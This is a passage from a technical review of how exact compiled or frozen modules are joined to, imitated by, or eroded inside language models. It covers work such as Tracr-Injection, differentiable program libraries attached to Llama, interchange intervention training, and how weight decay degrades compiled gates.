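The proof must show that the program finishes and doesn't run out of memory, as well as that its arithmetic is correct. RASP programs always finish, but a program with loops may run forever. Programmers usually write in a language such as C, and a proof about the C code applies to the instructions that actually run only if the compiler is correct. If Loom's unchecked assumption about FIND is false, the proof might not apply to those instructions.

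Neither proof covers the choice of p and x, which the host language model makes. If the host writes the program, one wrong token can produce a different valid program. For example, if it writes a subtraction instead of the addition in Percepta's example, the interpreter correctly runs that program and returns −2. A general processor therefore gives the host more ways to make a mistake than a single-purpose addition module does. Miscopying a number gives a wrong answer with either one, but the addition module can't subtract by mistake.

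Developers could reduce this risk by letting the host choose only from a list of verified programs and fill in the arguments. The host would still have to match each request to the right program. In LM², the host only has to decide whether to call a single component, and it got 4 of 60 decisions wrong.

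## Frozen modules joined to a model by rules or trained connections

In LM², a program outside the model controls when the compiled story writer takes over. Other designs put this control inside the system, in connections built around a fixed, exact component. These connections also supply the component's inputs and carry its result back to the host. Developers can write the connections as rules or train them.

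### Rules and learned switches

Neural Comprehension (Weng et al., 2024) combines a host language model with small networks compiled using Tracr for operations such as addition and subtraction. A rule determines when a compiled network chooses the next tokens in place of the host. After "47 + 85 =", for example, an adder would output 1, 3 and 2, and the host would write the rest of the sentence. A rule about symbols is easy to check, but it covers only the forms its author anticipated, so the host may still have to guess the answer to "47 plus 85".

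Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, argue that a calculator suits only very simple problems if it prints its answers directly. They also say Neural Comprehension can't combine operations or learn new tasks. Their claim about combining operations seems too strong, because a language model reads its own output and can use a printed answer in its next sum. Sah's modules work this way in word problems. But every intermediate result then has to pass through text, where the host model may miscopy it.

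A fixed rule can also use activations instead of text. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 design by Dhanraj and Eliasmith that applies a symbolic rule to the contents of one layer only if those contents pass a fixed similarity test.

OccamLLM (2024) and the Integrated Gated Calculator (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) learn when to switch to a calculator. OccamLLM keeps the host frozen and trains only the parts that use its activations to control a symbolic calculator, and a switch that chooses between the calculator's output and the host's. The Integrated Gated Calculator also takes its inputs from the host's activations. According to Lee, it performs one exact operation at a time and keeps no running total, so a longer calculation needs several calls. A learned switch can respond to wording that nobody listed in advance, but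 developers can't read it as they would a rule and can only measure how often it is right.

### Training on answers alone

Training a connection requires a signal that shows how to adjust its weights. Suppose the host has an ordinary calculator program, and a training example consists of the request "Add 3 and 4" and the answer 7. If the host sends 3 and 9, the calculator returns 12. Comparing 12 with 7 shows that the result is wrong, but not how to adjust the weights that chose the 9. Developers could label the correct inputs for every example, which is easy here but laborious for word problems with several steps.

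A differentiable module removes the need for these labels. Differentiable means that a small change in the inputs causes a small, calculable change in the output, so training can trace an error back through the module. Whole numbers don't allow small changes, but probabilities do. Let uᵢ be the probability that the interface assigns to i as the first number, and vⱼ the probability it assigns to j as the second. The module then gives the answer k the probability

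`P(k) = Σ uᵢ · vⱼ`, summed over all pairs with i + j = k

If the interface assigns probability 1 to 3 as the first number, and 0.8 to 4 and 0.2 to 9 as the second, the module gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 12 a probability of 0.2. The loss, −log P(7), is about 0.22. The derivative of P(7) with respect to v₄ is u₃, which is 1, while the derivative with respect to v₉ is 0. Training therefore shifts probability from 9 to 4 without a label for the 4.

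This signal can be weak at first. Suppose the sums wrap around at 128 and the interface spreads its guesses evenly over all 128 numbers. Every reading of the second number then contributes equally to P(7), so the gradient is the same for all of them, and training has to build on small random differences. Wrong readings can also produce the correct answer, since 2 + 5 makes 7 too, and only other examples can rule them out.

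Developers can train on answers without a differentiable module, but the alternatives have drawbacks. One alternative, gradient estimation, treats the module as a black box and infers how its inputs affect the result. Saldyt and Kambhampati consider this valuable but warn that it can need many samples or produce noisy gradients.

Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and makes the attempts that produced them more likely. Papailiopoulos applied it to a model with agent-written modules attached, and the model reached 80% on GSM8K, compared with 68% without the modules. On BIG-Bench Hard, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 41% to 54%, about as much as the modules alone. Combining them raised it to 60%, less than the sum of their separate gains, so the two methods evidently fix many of the same errors.

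### A differentiable computer attached to Llama

Saldyt and Kambhampati extended this idea from single sums to whole programs. They started from a differentiable computer that Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2016, added a library of compiled programs, and attached the combined system to Llama 3.2, Meta's open language model.

The computer has a memory, a set of registers (slots for the numbers in use), an instruction counter and a probability of halting. Numbers and addresses are one-hot vectors, or mixtures of them when the values are uncertain. Operations such as addition are lookup tables with an entry for every pair of inputs. A `call` instruction stores the current position in a register before jumping to a library program, so that the program can return to it.

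The instruction counter is also a probability distribution. If a condition is 90% true, the counter puts 90% of its probability on the jump's destination and 10% on the next line. The machine behaves like an ordinary computer only when every distribution puts all its probability on one possibility.

To use the computer, the host processes the request with every layer except the last. In the one-billion-weight version of Llama, this produces a vector of 2,048 numbers. A trained layer converts the vector into the initial contents of the memory and registers, and assigns a probability to each library program. All the programs run, and the system weights their results by these probabilities. A final layer turns the weighted result into an answer, such as a number or a sorted list. Training changes every weight in the host but leaves the programs frozen. Training only the host's last layers worked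 less well.

Saldyt and Kambhampati first gave a tiny four-layer transformer a calculator for numbers up to 127 and 45,151 examples such as "Add 3 and 4", without labels for the inputs. It scored 99.2% on unseen requests after 62 passes through the data and 100% after 132. Llama 3.2 learned to use the same calculator perfectly within nine passes, and one for numbers up to 255 within four. The researchers' earlier workshop paper, *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024), had covered only a small transformer.

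The researchers consider the larger calculator sufficient for word problems like those in GSM8K. That seems optimistic, since Sah traced a GSM8K calculation of 5 × 250 = 1250. A table for one operation on 256 numbers, with one-hot answers, has 256³ (about 16.8 million) entries, and doubling the range of numbers makes it eight times larger.

Circuits built from logic gates scale much better. To make an "and" gate differentiable, one replaces "a and b" with the product a · b, which gives the same results for 0 and 1 and also accepts values in between. In the experiments, though, networks learned to use tables more easily than circuits. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore propose training a model with a table, then replacing the table with a circuit or even an ordinary calculator that takes the same inputs. If the replacement works, the module needs to be differentiable only during training.

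The system did much worse at sorting. It sorted only 36.5% of eight-letter strings, 35.0% of ten-letter strings and 33.4% of twelve-letter strings, even though the compiled program, a 42-instruction insertion sort, is correct. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the interface. Llama's tokens often contain several letters, so the host has to recover individual letters while learning only from the sorted result. They also note that a sort can run for hundreds of steps, and the gradient must pass through each step as if it were another layer.

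Neither explanation quite fits the scores. Going from eight letters to twelve raises insertion sort's worst-case number of comparisons from 28 to 66, but accuracy fell by only three percentage points. If the interface's errors on each letter were independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 22%. Failures may instead be concentrated in strings that the tokeniser splits awkwardly. In a separate test with Fibonacci numbers, accuracy was 86% after 8 steps, 46% after 32 and 100% after 48, so it didn't decline steadily with depth either. More training data raised accuracy at 32 steps to 89%.

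Uncertainty also builds up over long programs. If each of 200 steps keeps 99.9% of the probability on the correct value, only 82% remains at the end. Loom prevents this drift by rounding after every instruction, but rounding blocks the gradient needed for training, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same.

Saldyt and Kambhampati accept that a model may not learn to use a differentiable tool correctly, and they don't propose to replace conventional tool use entirely. Two designs from November 2026 leave the host model frozen and train only the parts around it, as OccamLLM does. Both use discrete choices after training.

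### The theorem that the compiled part adds no error

*The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) applies compiled modules to science rather than language. Researchers often know an equation except for its constants or one of its terms. The compiler turns the known part into a frozen, differentiable module, and training supplies the rest. The module is an ordered list of standard operations in PyTorch, a neural network library, rather than a set of weight matrices like Tracr's. Its output matches the source program's to floating-point precision, as long as no operation divides by zero or takes the square root or logarithm of an invalid number.

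The paper sketches a proof of a result that applies equally to language models. Let M be the compiled module, P its source program and π the learned part that turns raw input x into inputs for M. If training finds the correct mapping π*, then

`M(π*(x)) = P(π*(x))`

for every input in the module's safe domain, including inputs unlike the training data. All approximation error therefore comes from the learned part.

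In the terms of an assume-guarantee contract, the theorem proves that the guarantee holds if the assumption does, but it doesn't prove the assumption. It also doesn't limit the size of the error when the assumption fails, because an exact module can magnify a small error in its input. For example, a module that cubes its input turns 5 into 125. If the learned part supplies 5.1 instead, the module returns about 132.7, so an input error of 0.1 becomes an output error of about 7.7.

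Sheneman's experiments use equations and small networks, with no language model. In the largest set, the compiler received 15 physics formulas, each with one to three unknown constants, and training estimated the constants from noisy data. The estimates were within 1% of the true values for 13 formulas. The error was about 20% for a formula from relativity and over 95% for an oscillator, where many wrong frequencies fit the data better than nearby values did. In both cases, training settled on the wrong constants even though the program was correct and its gradients were exact.

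In another experiment, on heat spreading along a rod, the compiled model recovered the material's heat diffusivity almost perfectly. A physics-informed network, which is trained with a penalty for violating the heat equation but can still violate it, was off by 93%. Sheneman acknowledges that this network used a standard configuration and might improve with tuning. The same equation written by hand in PyTorch performed identically to the compiled one, so the advantage comes from holding the equation fixed, not from the compiler. The compiler mainly saves work when there are many equations to write and combine.

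The most relevant failure for grafted modules comes from Sheneman's experiment with a swinging pendulum. Sheneman compiled the gravity term with one adjustable constant and let a small network learn the friction. Training set the constant to 5.16 instead of the correct 9.81 because the network had learned part of the gravity term. The combined model still predicted the motion much better than a purely learned one. Good predictions therefore don't show that the compiled part computes what its author intended, and this problem becomes more serious when the learned part is a whole language model.

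### When the frozen part was itself learned

Neural algorithmic reasoning also attaches a specialised component to a language model, but the component is a network trained to imitate an algorithm. In TransNAR (Bounsi et al., 2024), this network first learns from examples that a known algorithm generates, including hints about the algorithm's intermediate steps. The language model then uses the network's internal representation of a problem to answer questions about it.

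Saldyt and Kambhampati argue that compiling the algorithm would take fewer resources and be more reliable, since both methods require the source algorithm. A learned imitation might reach 99% accuracy on problems like its training examples, but its accuracy on others is not guaranteed. TransNAR also receives a ready-made graph of each problem along with the text, so it avoids the step that was so difficult for the sorting system. However, a graph network can be easier to train than older differentiable computers, and its structure is more like the host's than a register machine's is.

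Errors in learned components can grow rapidly when the components are chained. Sheneman trained small networks to perform operations such as squaring, adding one and cubing on numbers from −2 to 2, then ran them one after another. Compiled versions made no error. The learned chain for square, add one and cube had a mean squared error of 1,400 on inputs from the original range and 5.9 billion on a range four times as wide. The comparison puts the learned networks at a disadvantage, because squaring 2 gives 4, which is outside the range on which the next network trained.

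A learned component can still be exact if its values are discrete, as in the story writer inside LM². Chawla and Dhiman point to a related method, differentiable logic gate networks, whose gates are soft during training and become ordinary yes-or-no gates afterwards.

*A Tool in the Forward Pass* (Granitzer et al., November 2026) applies a similar idea inside a small language model. As Lee describes it, the host model stays frozen, and a trained reader converts its activations into a tape, a row of discrete symbols. A second network rewrites the tape, and a trained writer returns the result to the host. The second network learns its task and is then frozen, so it isn't a compiled module. During training, the system makes soft choices among symbols, but in use it always takes the most likely one. If the second network has nothing to contribute, it writes an empty tape, which closes a gate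 and leaves the host's output unchanged.

The system solved all 750 of BIG-Bench Hard's object-tracking problems. This doesn't prove that the tape network is correct, but a discrete tape makes a proof more feasible. If the network handled one swap at a time among seven objects, there would be 5,040 arrangements and 21 swaps, or 105,840 cases. A computer could test them all, as Sah did with 576 logical formulas. These tests wouldn't prove that the reader component is correct, because its inputs are activations from open-ended text.

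### How reliably a trained interface can read

Lee tested a reader of this type on very long inputs, where the task is to follow five items through a series of rearrangements. A small trained component, the selector, reads the ninth-layer activations of a frozen model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, at the end of each event and identifies the rearrangement. Exact integer code outside the network then updates the order of the items, using a table with a row and a column for each of the 120 possible rearrangements. This code isn't a compiled module, but the selector does the same job as a module's interface.

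The division of labour suits the host's abilities. Without visible reasoning, the 0.8-billion-weight model gave the right order in 296 of 299 tests with one event, but in only 2 of 299 tests with two. It could read an event but not combine two. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve this task in a single pass for inputs of every length. That result concerns very long inputs, so it doesn't explain the failures at two events.

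Lee trained the selector with the correct label for every event, whereas Saldyt and Kambhampati used only final answers. The labels needed no manual work because a program generated the events. In the first test, the selector read 299 sequences of 43,687 events each, about 13 million events, without a mistake. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of similar sequences would be error-free. If errors were independent, that rate would require fewer than one misreading in about four million events.

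The same selector did almost as well on another machine, reading 298 of 299 new sequences correctly. Its one misreading, at event 278, made the recorded order wrong for the rest of the sequence. A later test gave 472 correct readings out of 473. The bounds apply only to the tested format, and a selector trained on two formats of a different benchmark read a third format no better than chance.

Even a good reader may make errors at the start of the text. In an early test, the selector misread the first event in 21 of 23 sequences, always in the same way. Lee fixed this by inserting three dummy events at the beginning and ignoring their readings. The cause is uncertain, but Granite's arithmetic module also performed poorly when a sum came at the start of the input.

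A component that keeps a running record also needs a different way to abstain. An adder can leave its gate shut and let the host answer, but skipping one rearrangement makes all later positions unreliable. In a pilot, silently skipping doubtful events reduced the share of correct final orders from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. Lee's system can instead keep several possible orders until later information settles which is correct. In a replay of recorded errors, this kept it from labelling any wrong order as exact. But in long sequences without such information, it could not give a single exact order at 74% to 99.7% of positions.

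Ordinary prose is much harder for a model to read than generated events. Lee fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on 61,666 records from software projects, then asked it to infer from people's comments what value they had changed a field to. It was right for 68.8% of 500 free-form comments, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how often each value had occurred in the training projects. Some comments don't contain the answer. For example, "moving this to the next release" doesn't identify the release. When the model acted only on its most confident predictions, it made no errors but answered only 22 of the 500.

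### Which parts are compiled, trained and verified

In these designs, exactness belongs to the fixed part, while the evidence for trained connections comes from tests. The table separates the two.

| Design | Fixed part | Trained part | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Comprehension | Compiled networks | Host | The compiled networks follow known programs |
| OccamLLM | Host and symbolic calculator | Connections and switch | The calculator is exact for the inputs it receives |
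| Integrated Gated Calculator | Calculator | Host, connections and gate | The calculator is exact for the inputs it receives |
| Saldyt and Kambhampati | Compiled computer and program library | Host and connections | Programs run exactly on one-hot inputs; tests cover the connections |
| TransNAR | Learned imitation of an algorithm | Language model and connections | Tests only |
| Sheneman | Compiled equations | Constants or a small network | Proof sketch for the equations, none for what training finds |
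| Granitzer and colleagues | Host and learned tape network | Reader, writer and gate | 750 test problems |
| Lee | Host and table of rearrangements | Selector | The table is exact; tests give a statistical bound for the selector |

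## Training a network to imitate a compiled program

Most of the designs so far keep an exact component in the finished system. Developers can also use a compiled model purely as a teacher. They run it alongside a host model, train the host until its internal states match the compiled model's, then discard the compiled model. The host needs no extra width, gate or custom code, and it can store the program's variables in whatever form suits its own normalisation. But all of its weights come from training, so a proof about the compiled model doesn't apply to the host.

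A network contains a program if its weights carry out the program's steps for every input in the guaranteed domain. Copying an exact circuit into a host is meant to achieve this. Training a network to imitate a program makes its outputs, and perhaps its internal states, match the program's on the training examples, but even a close imitation can fail on other inputs that the program handles correctly.

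### Tracr-Injection

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) taught three Tracr programs to GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019. One program counts the x's in a string, one adds two numbers, and one checks whether brackets balance. The last program allows brackets of different types to overlap, so "[(])" counts as balanced.

GPT-2's residual stream has more entries than the compiled model's and uses them differently. The researchers therefore train a matrix M that maps the host's vector hᵢ after layer i to the compiled model's vector cᵢ at the same layer. Applying M to the trained host's vectors at the four brackets of "[(])" recovers the program's running counts, which are 0, 1, 1, 1 for "(" and 0, 0, 0, 1 for ")".

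Training minimises the sum of three losses:

`L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL`, with `L_ALG = (1/k) · Σ (1 − cos(M·hᵢ, cᵢ))`

L_CE falls as the host gives the correct answer a higher probability. L_ALG is computed over the k layers of the compiled model and is zero when every translated vector points in the same direction as its compiled counterpart. L_KL is the KL divergence from the original GPT-2 on web text, and it penalises changes to the host's other behaviour.

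The host could satisfy L_ALG by writing the program's variables where M reads them, and still compute its answer without them. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto alter the residual stream after layer k during training. They keep the part that M reads and replace the rest with the corresponding part from another training example. If the input is "211 + 123 =" and the rest of the vector comes from a different sum, the host can get 334 only from the part that was kept.

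The baseline is the same fine-tuning without L_ALG or the swap. The unmodified GPT-2 scored at most 0.1% on any task. Neither method noticeably damaged the model's next-word predictions.

| Test | In the compiled program's domain? | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets like those in training | Yes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Last bracket missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Three times as many brackets | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
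| A new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Sums like those in training | Yes | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Carries through every column, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Four-digit sums | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Decimals | No | 0% | 0% |
| Counting in strings like those in training | Yes | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Strings of x's only | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Every y replaced with z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
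| Strings three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

An exact copy of the compiled program would also fail on four-digit sums and long strings, where the scores were 0.9% and 2.8%, because the compiled adder handles at most three digits and the compiled counter at most 60 tokens. Tests within these limits are more informative because the compiled program gets all of them right. The counting program ignores every letter except x, so replacing y with z can't affect its answer. The host's accuracy dropped from 99.2% to 4.6% after this change, so it can't be running that program.

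Bracket matching went much better, but the program wasn't the only reason. At three times the training length, the host scored 98.5% on inputs that the compiled model doesn't support. A high score is also easier to get on this task because there are only two possible answers. In the test with a missing bracket, the correct answer is always "no", so a bias towards "no" would raise the score.

### What the noise test shows

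Vergara-Browne and Soto also tested whether the host uses the matched part of its residual stream. After the last matched layer, they added noise in the directions that encode the program's answer, and then in an equal number of random directions. Noise in the answer's directions lowered accuracy more than noise in random directions at every strength they tried. They report this test only for bracket matching.

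The result is good evidence that the later layers read the answer from the place where M finds it, but they would also do so in a host that worked out the answer by a shortcut and then wrote it there. The swap during training has the same limitation, because the answer is already in the matched part by layer k. Neither procedure checks whether changing an intermediate count changes the answer as the program requires.

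Even a variable that the host uses can have the wrong value on an unfamiliar input. If a string contains 30 x's but the host's counter has reached only 17, the later layers will read the counter correctly and print 17. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the host doesn't seem to represent the program's variables on inputs very different from its training examples.

### Training on swapped internal states

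Interchange intervention training does check the intermediate steps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, assign each variable V of a program to a group of neurons in a network. They run the program on one input, the base b, but give V the value it would have for another input, the source s. They do the same in the network by copying the assigned neurons' activations from s. Training then makes the network's output match the program's:

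`L_int = Σ Loss(program(b, V from s), network(b, neurons of V from s))`

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. The program stores a in one variable and b in another, then combines them. The network computes

`h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b` and `h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b`

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy h₁ from the source. The program combines a 1 with a 1 and outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". It normally relies on a little of each input leaking into the other's neuron, which the program doesn't do. Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, and a single training step fixed all six.

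Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps have matching effects in both. The network must then also give the right answer on every input, since swapping an input with itself changes nothing. But the proof requires zero loss on every pair, and Vergara-Browne and Soto's adder, trained on numbers up to 450, has about 200,000 sums and 40 billion pairs of sums. Developers therefore train and test on a random sample of pairs, which gives them a measured success rate instead of a guarantee.

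One of their experiments compares interchange intervention training with training that only makes variables decodable. The network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three it must name. The test uses digits in positions where they never appeared during training. Ordinary training scored 0%, and so did training that also made each digit readable by a linear classifier, which resembles Tracr-Injection's L_ALG. Interchange intervention training scored 93.9%, but only 0.09% without swaps between different positions in the grid. Simply swapping the images to make new training examples reached 90.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from seeing the digits in new combinations.

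The method still did poorly on longer outputs. On commands with more steps than any in the training data, it scored 10.2%, or 25.8% when combined with decodability training.

### The strict version

Interchange intervention training never touches neurons that have no assigned variable, so those neurons can do part of the work unnoticed. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this happens in practice. Their strict version adds a loss for the unassigned parts:

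`L_strict = Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network(b, unassigned part from s))`

If replacing an unassigned part's activations changes the answer, training penalises the network.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained this way, 85 of them to imitate Tracr programs. Its 16 main models scored 100% on both types of swap. The weights of a network trained to imitate `frac_prevs` look much like those of an ordinary trained network, whereas most of the compiled weights are zero. The networks that Khan and colleagues gave to AI agents to explain came from InterpBench.

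These scores come from random validation examples. Gupta and colleagues note that the strict loss keeps the unassigned parts constant only for inputs like those in training. Replacing an unassigned part's activations with their average did not change the answers, but setting them to zero did. The researchers think this may mean that the intended circuits are "not entirely true", though they point out that zeroing is widely considered an unreliable test. Each network is tiny and performs a single task, so the method has not yet been shown to work inside a general language model.

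The reliability of swap tests also depends on how the program is mapped to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm. With non-linear maps, even networks with random weights passed over 80% of swap tests. Tracr-Injection avoids this problem by using a linear map, and InterpBench avoids it by fixing in advance which attention heads and feed-forward layers correspond to which parts of the program.

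Swaps can also create internal states that no real input produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5 in the example above. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a loss that pulls such states towards natural ones.

### What the training examples leave undetermined

Even a record of every intermediate value may not be enough to teach a network a program. *ALTA* trained a network to reproduce the complete internal record of a compiled program that decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained only the feed-forward layers and compiled everything else. Training strings had up to 20 digits and test strings had 21 to 40.

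Three compiled programs for this task were all perfect, but their trained imitations were not:

- A program that passes a running result from one numbered position to the next failed on longer strings, because no example had used the positions beyond 20.
- A program that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is even failed when there were more ones than in any training example.
- A program that passes the running result to the next position without using position numbers worked at every length tested.

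A theorem in *ALTA* explains the difference. If removing part of a program changes no results on the training data, some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting those results. Training on that data therefore provides no signal for setting them correctly. This may also explain Tracr-Injection's trouble with strings of x's. Tracr can give each possible count its own direction, and random strings of x's and y's rarely contain very high counts.

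Sometimes training finds the right program anyway. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do schoolbook arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the network reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves. The training data recorded these actions but not the internal states of the program that produced them. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, some networks correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, which can take 50 million steps.

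The examples alone can't explain this success. Papazov and colleagues constructed a wrong controller that takes the right actions on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It isn't much more complicated than the correct controller, with 14 internal states instead of 11. They suspect that their training method favours rules that generalise, but they don't yet know why or how reliably.

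Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and calculate a test length at which agreement guarantees agreement on all longer inputs. A proof that they agree on all longer inputs has to use the structure of the particular controller.

### Turning an imitation back into a program

Papazov and colleagues obtained such proofs by extracting an explicit program from each trained network. One method groups similar internal states until they form a consistent table of states and transitions. Another, for networks whose weights represent probabilities, keeps only the most probable transition in each case. GPT-6 Astra then wrote correctness proofs for eight extracted controllers, and the researchers checked the proofs. Some of these controllers do binary or decimal arithmetic on numbers of any length. Others can run any program for a Turing machine with a binary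 alphabet, a simple type of computer.

The proofs cover the extracted tables and carry over to the trained networks only under further assumptions, for example that a network's internal state never drifts too far from the corresponding state in the table. The researchers support these assumptions with tests but don't prove them. They also prove that any such table can be written exactly as network weights. Developers could therefore discard the trained network and compile the extracted table into a new one that contains the program.

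Another option is to force the network to use discrete states while it runs, much as Loom rounds its memory after every instruction. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained such networks on the state transitions of several known algorithms. The networks got perfect test scores, and their design let the researchers prove them correct for any input. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to a transformer, converting its internal state into discrete symbols after each round of computation.

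Extracting a program from an ordinary transformer is harder because its internal states are continuous and need not fit a table. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Bakalova (2026) extracted programs from small transformers that had learned simple tasks and still worked on longer inputs. GPT-2-large is far bigger. After Tracr-Injection, its counting and addition also fail on inputs that the original programs handle, so a faithful extraction would recover a different program from the one the researchers tried to inject.

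## How training erodes compiled weights

Training that starts from random weights may never reach an exact program, even when guided by the program's internal states. Developers can start from compiled weights instead. Fine-tuning a host model also trains any compiled module inside it, unless developers exclude the module. The module starts out exact, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it that way. Erosion is the loss of this exact behaviour as training changes the module's weights.

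### Rules as a starting point

The idea of training compiled weights is over thirty years old. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, turn logical rules into weights and then train the network on examples. The rule "if A and B, then C" becomes a unit that computes

`C = 1 / (1 + e^−(4A + 4B − 6))`

Both weights are 4 and the threshold is 6. The unit outputs 0.88 if A and B are both 1, and 0.12 if only one is. An "or" rule has the same weights and a threshold of 2, and a condition that must be false gets a weight of −4. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, the first rule's unit feeds into the second's. Towell and Shavlik also add connections with weights near zero between units that the rules leave unconnected, so that training can add conditions the experts missed.

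They applied the method to recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. Biologists had written rules for identifying a promoter by the bases at certain positions, but the rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters among 106 test sequences. After training, with each sequence held out in turn, the network built from these rules made 4 errors, compared with 8 for a network that started from random weights.

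Training was meant to change the compiled weights here, because the rules were wrong. Such changes cannot make a correct adder more accurate.

Training can also change what the intermediate units represent. Suppose a unit stands for a pattern 35 bases before the gene, and most promoters in the training data also share a base somewhere else. One of the near-zero connections can grow until the unit responds mainly to that other base. The unit's label is then wrong, though the network's answers on similar data may improve. Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) presents a method for turning trained networks back into rules, which relies on the assumption that training has not changed the units' meanings much.

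### A faster program for familiar data

Training can also replace a correct program with a different one. In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) compiled general programs into the weights of a small differentiable computer, then trained those weights so the programs would run faster on a particular kind of data. Each row of the weight matrices encodes one line of the program.

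One program finds the k-th element of a linked list. Each element of such a list occupies two memory cells, one with the address of the next element and one with a value. The elements can be anywhere in memory, so the program follows the addresses one by one. In the training data, however, every list was stored in order from cell 3. Training found a program that skips the loop and reads the cell at address

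`2k + 2`

For the list 4, 5, 6, 7 with k = 3, this gives cell 8, which contains the correct value, 6. But the paper also shows the same list scattered through memory, with the 6 in cell 12 and the 7 in cell 8. In that layout, the compiled program would return 6 and the trained program would return 7.

The average number of steps fell from 18 to 11. In 19% of runs, training produced a faster program that was right on all test cases like the training examples. Another program added two numbers by repeatedly adding 1, and in 12% of runs training found a faster way, such as using the machine's single add instruction. This change is correct for all inputs, so training doesn't always break a specification. But the loss doesn't distinguish a change that breaks the specification from one that preserves it, because both programs are right on every training example.

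Bunel and colleagues wanted this effect, so they penalized every extra step. Language model training usually has no such penalty, but other parts of it can have a similar effect.

### Why training changes correct weights

A training step changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. If a weight matters only in a case that never occurs in the training data, its gradient is zero. The addition modules that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote have parts that carry a digit across seven or eight columns. Such long carries are so rare in random sums that fine-tuning on ordinary text would almost never exercise these parts.

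A zero gradient would leave the weight alone if it were the only influence. But most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage needlessly large ones. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the update is

`w ← w − η · (gradient + λw)`

If the gradient is zero, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, a weight that began at w₀ is

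`w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · w₀`

Suppose η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the weight has shrunk to 37% of its original value. In Towell and Shavlik's "and" unit, both weights fall from 4 to 1.47. Many recipes exempt thresholds from decay, so the threshold stays at 6. With both inputs on, the unit now receives 2.94, less than half its threshold.

| Unit | Output with both inputs on | Output with one input on |
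|---|---|---|
| As compiled (weights 4, threshold 6) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weights decay, threshold exempt | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Weights and threshold both decay | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The gate in the second row never opens. It had already failed after about 2,900 steps, when the weights had lost a quarter of their size. In the third row, the unit's outputs still lean towards the right answer, but they are closer together, so later units designed for values near 0 and 1 may process them incorrectly.

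These settings suit long training runs, but fine-tuning often shrinks weights much more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.1%, and the gate would keep working for nearly three million steps. In a short fine-tuning run, weight decay is therefore a minor threat to a module with wide margins, and changes driven by the training examples matter more.

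Those changes can favour a simpler rule that fits the sample. For example, a unit can also compute "A and B" by outputting A + B − 1, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. If B is 1 in every training example, training can reduce B's weight from 1 to 0 and move the offset from −1 to 0 without changing the unit's output on any of them, and the smaller weights lower the decay penalty. But the unit then computes just "A", so its output is wrong when A is 1 and B is 0.

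Real training data contain many such regularities. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote weights by hand that let BERT, a language model from 2018, solve simple logic puzzles exactly. Each puzzle consists of some facts, some if-then rules and a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows. The researchers also trained an ordinary BERT on 560,000 puzzles (less those set aside for testing). It scored 95.5% on the hardest puzzles, which need six steps of reasoning, but only 57.3%, close to guessing, on six-step puzzles generated in a different way.

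The trained model had partly relied on the number of rules in a puzzle. More rules make it easier to prove a statement, and in puzzles with 80 rules the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. When the researchers removed most of this correlation from the training data, the score on the other puzzles rose to 68.1%. They argue that there are too many such correlations to remove them all. The model didn't start from the hand-written weights, so the experiment shows which solutions training tends to find, not how quickly it moves away from an exact one.

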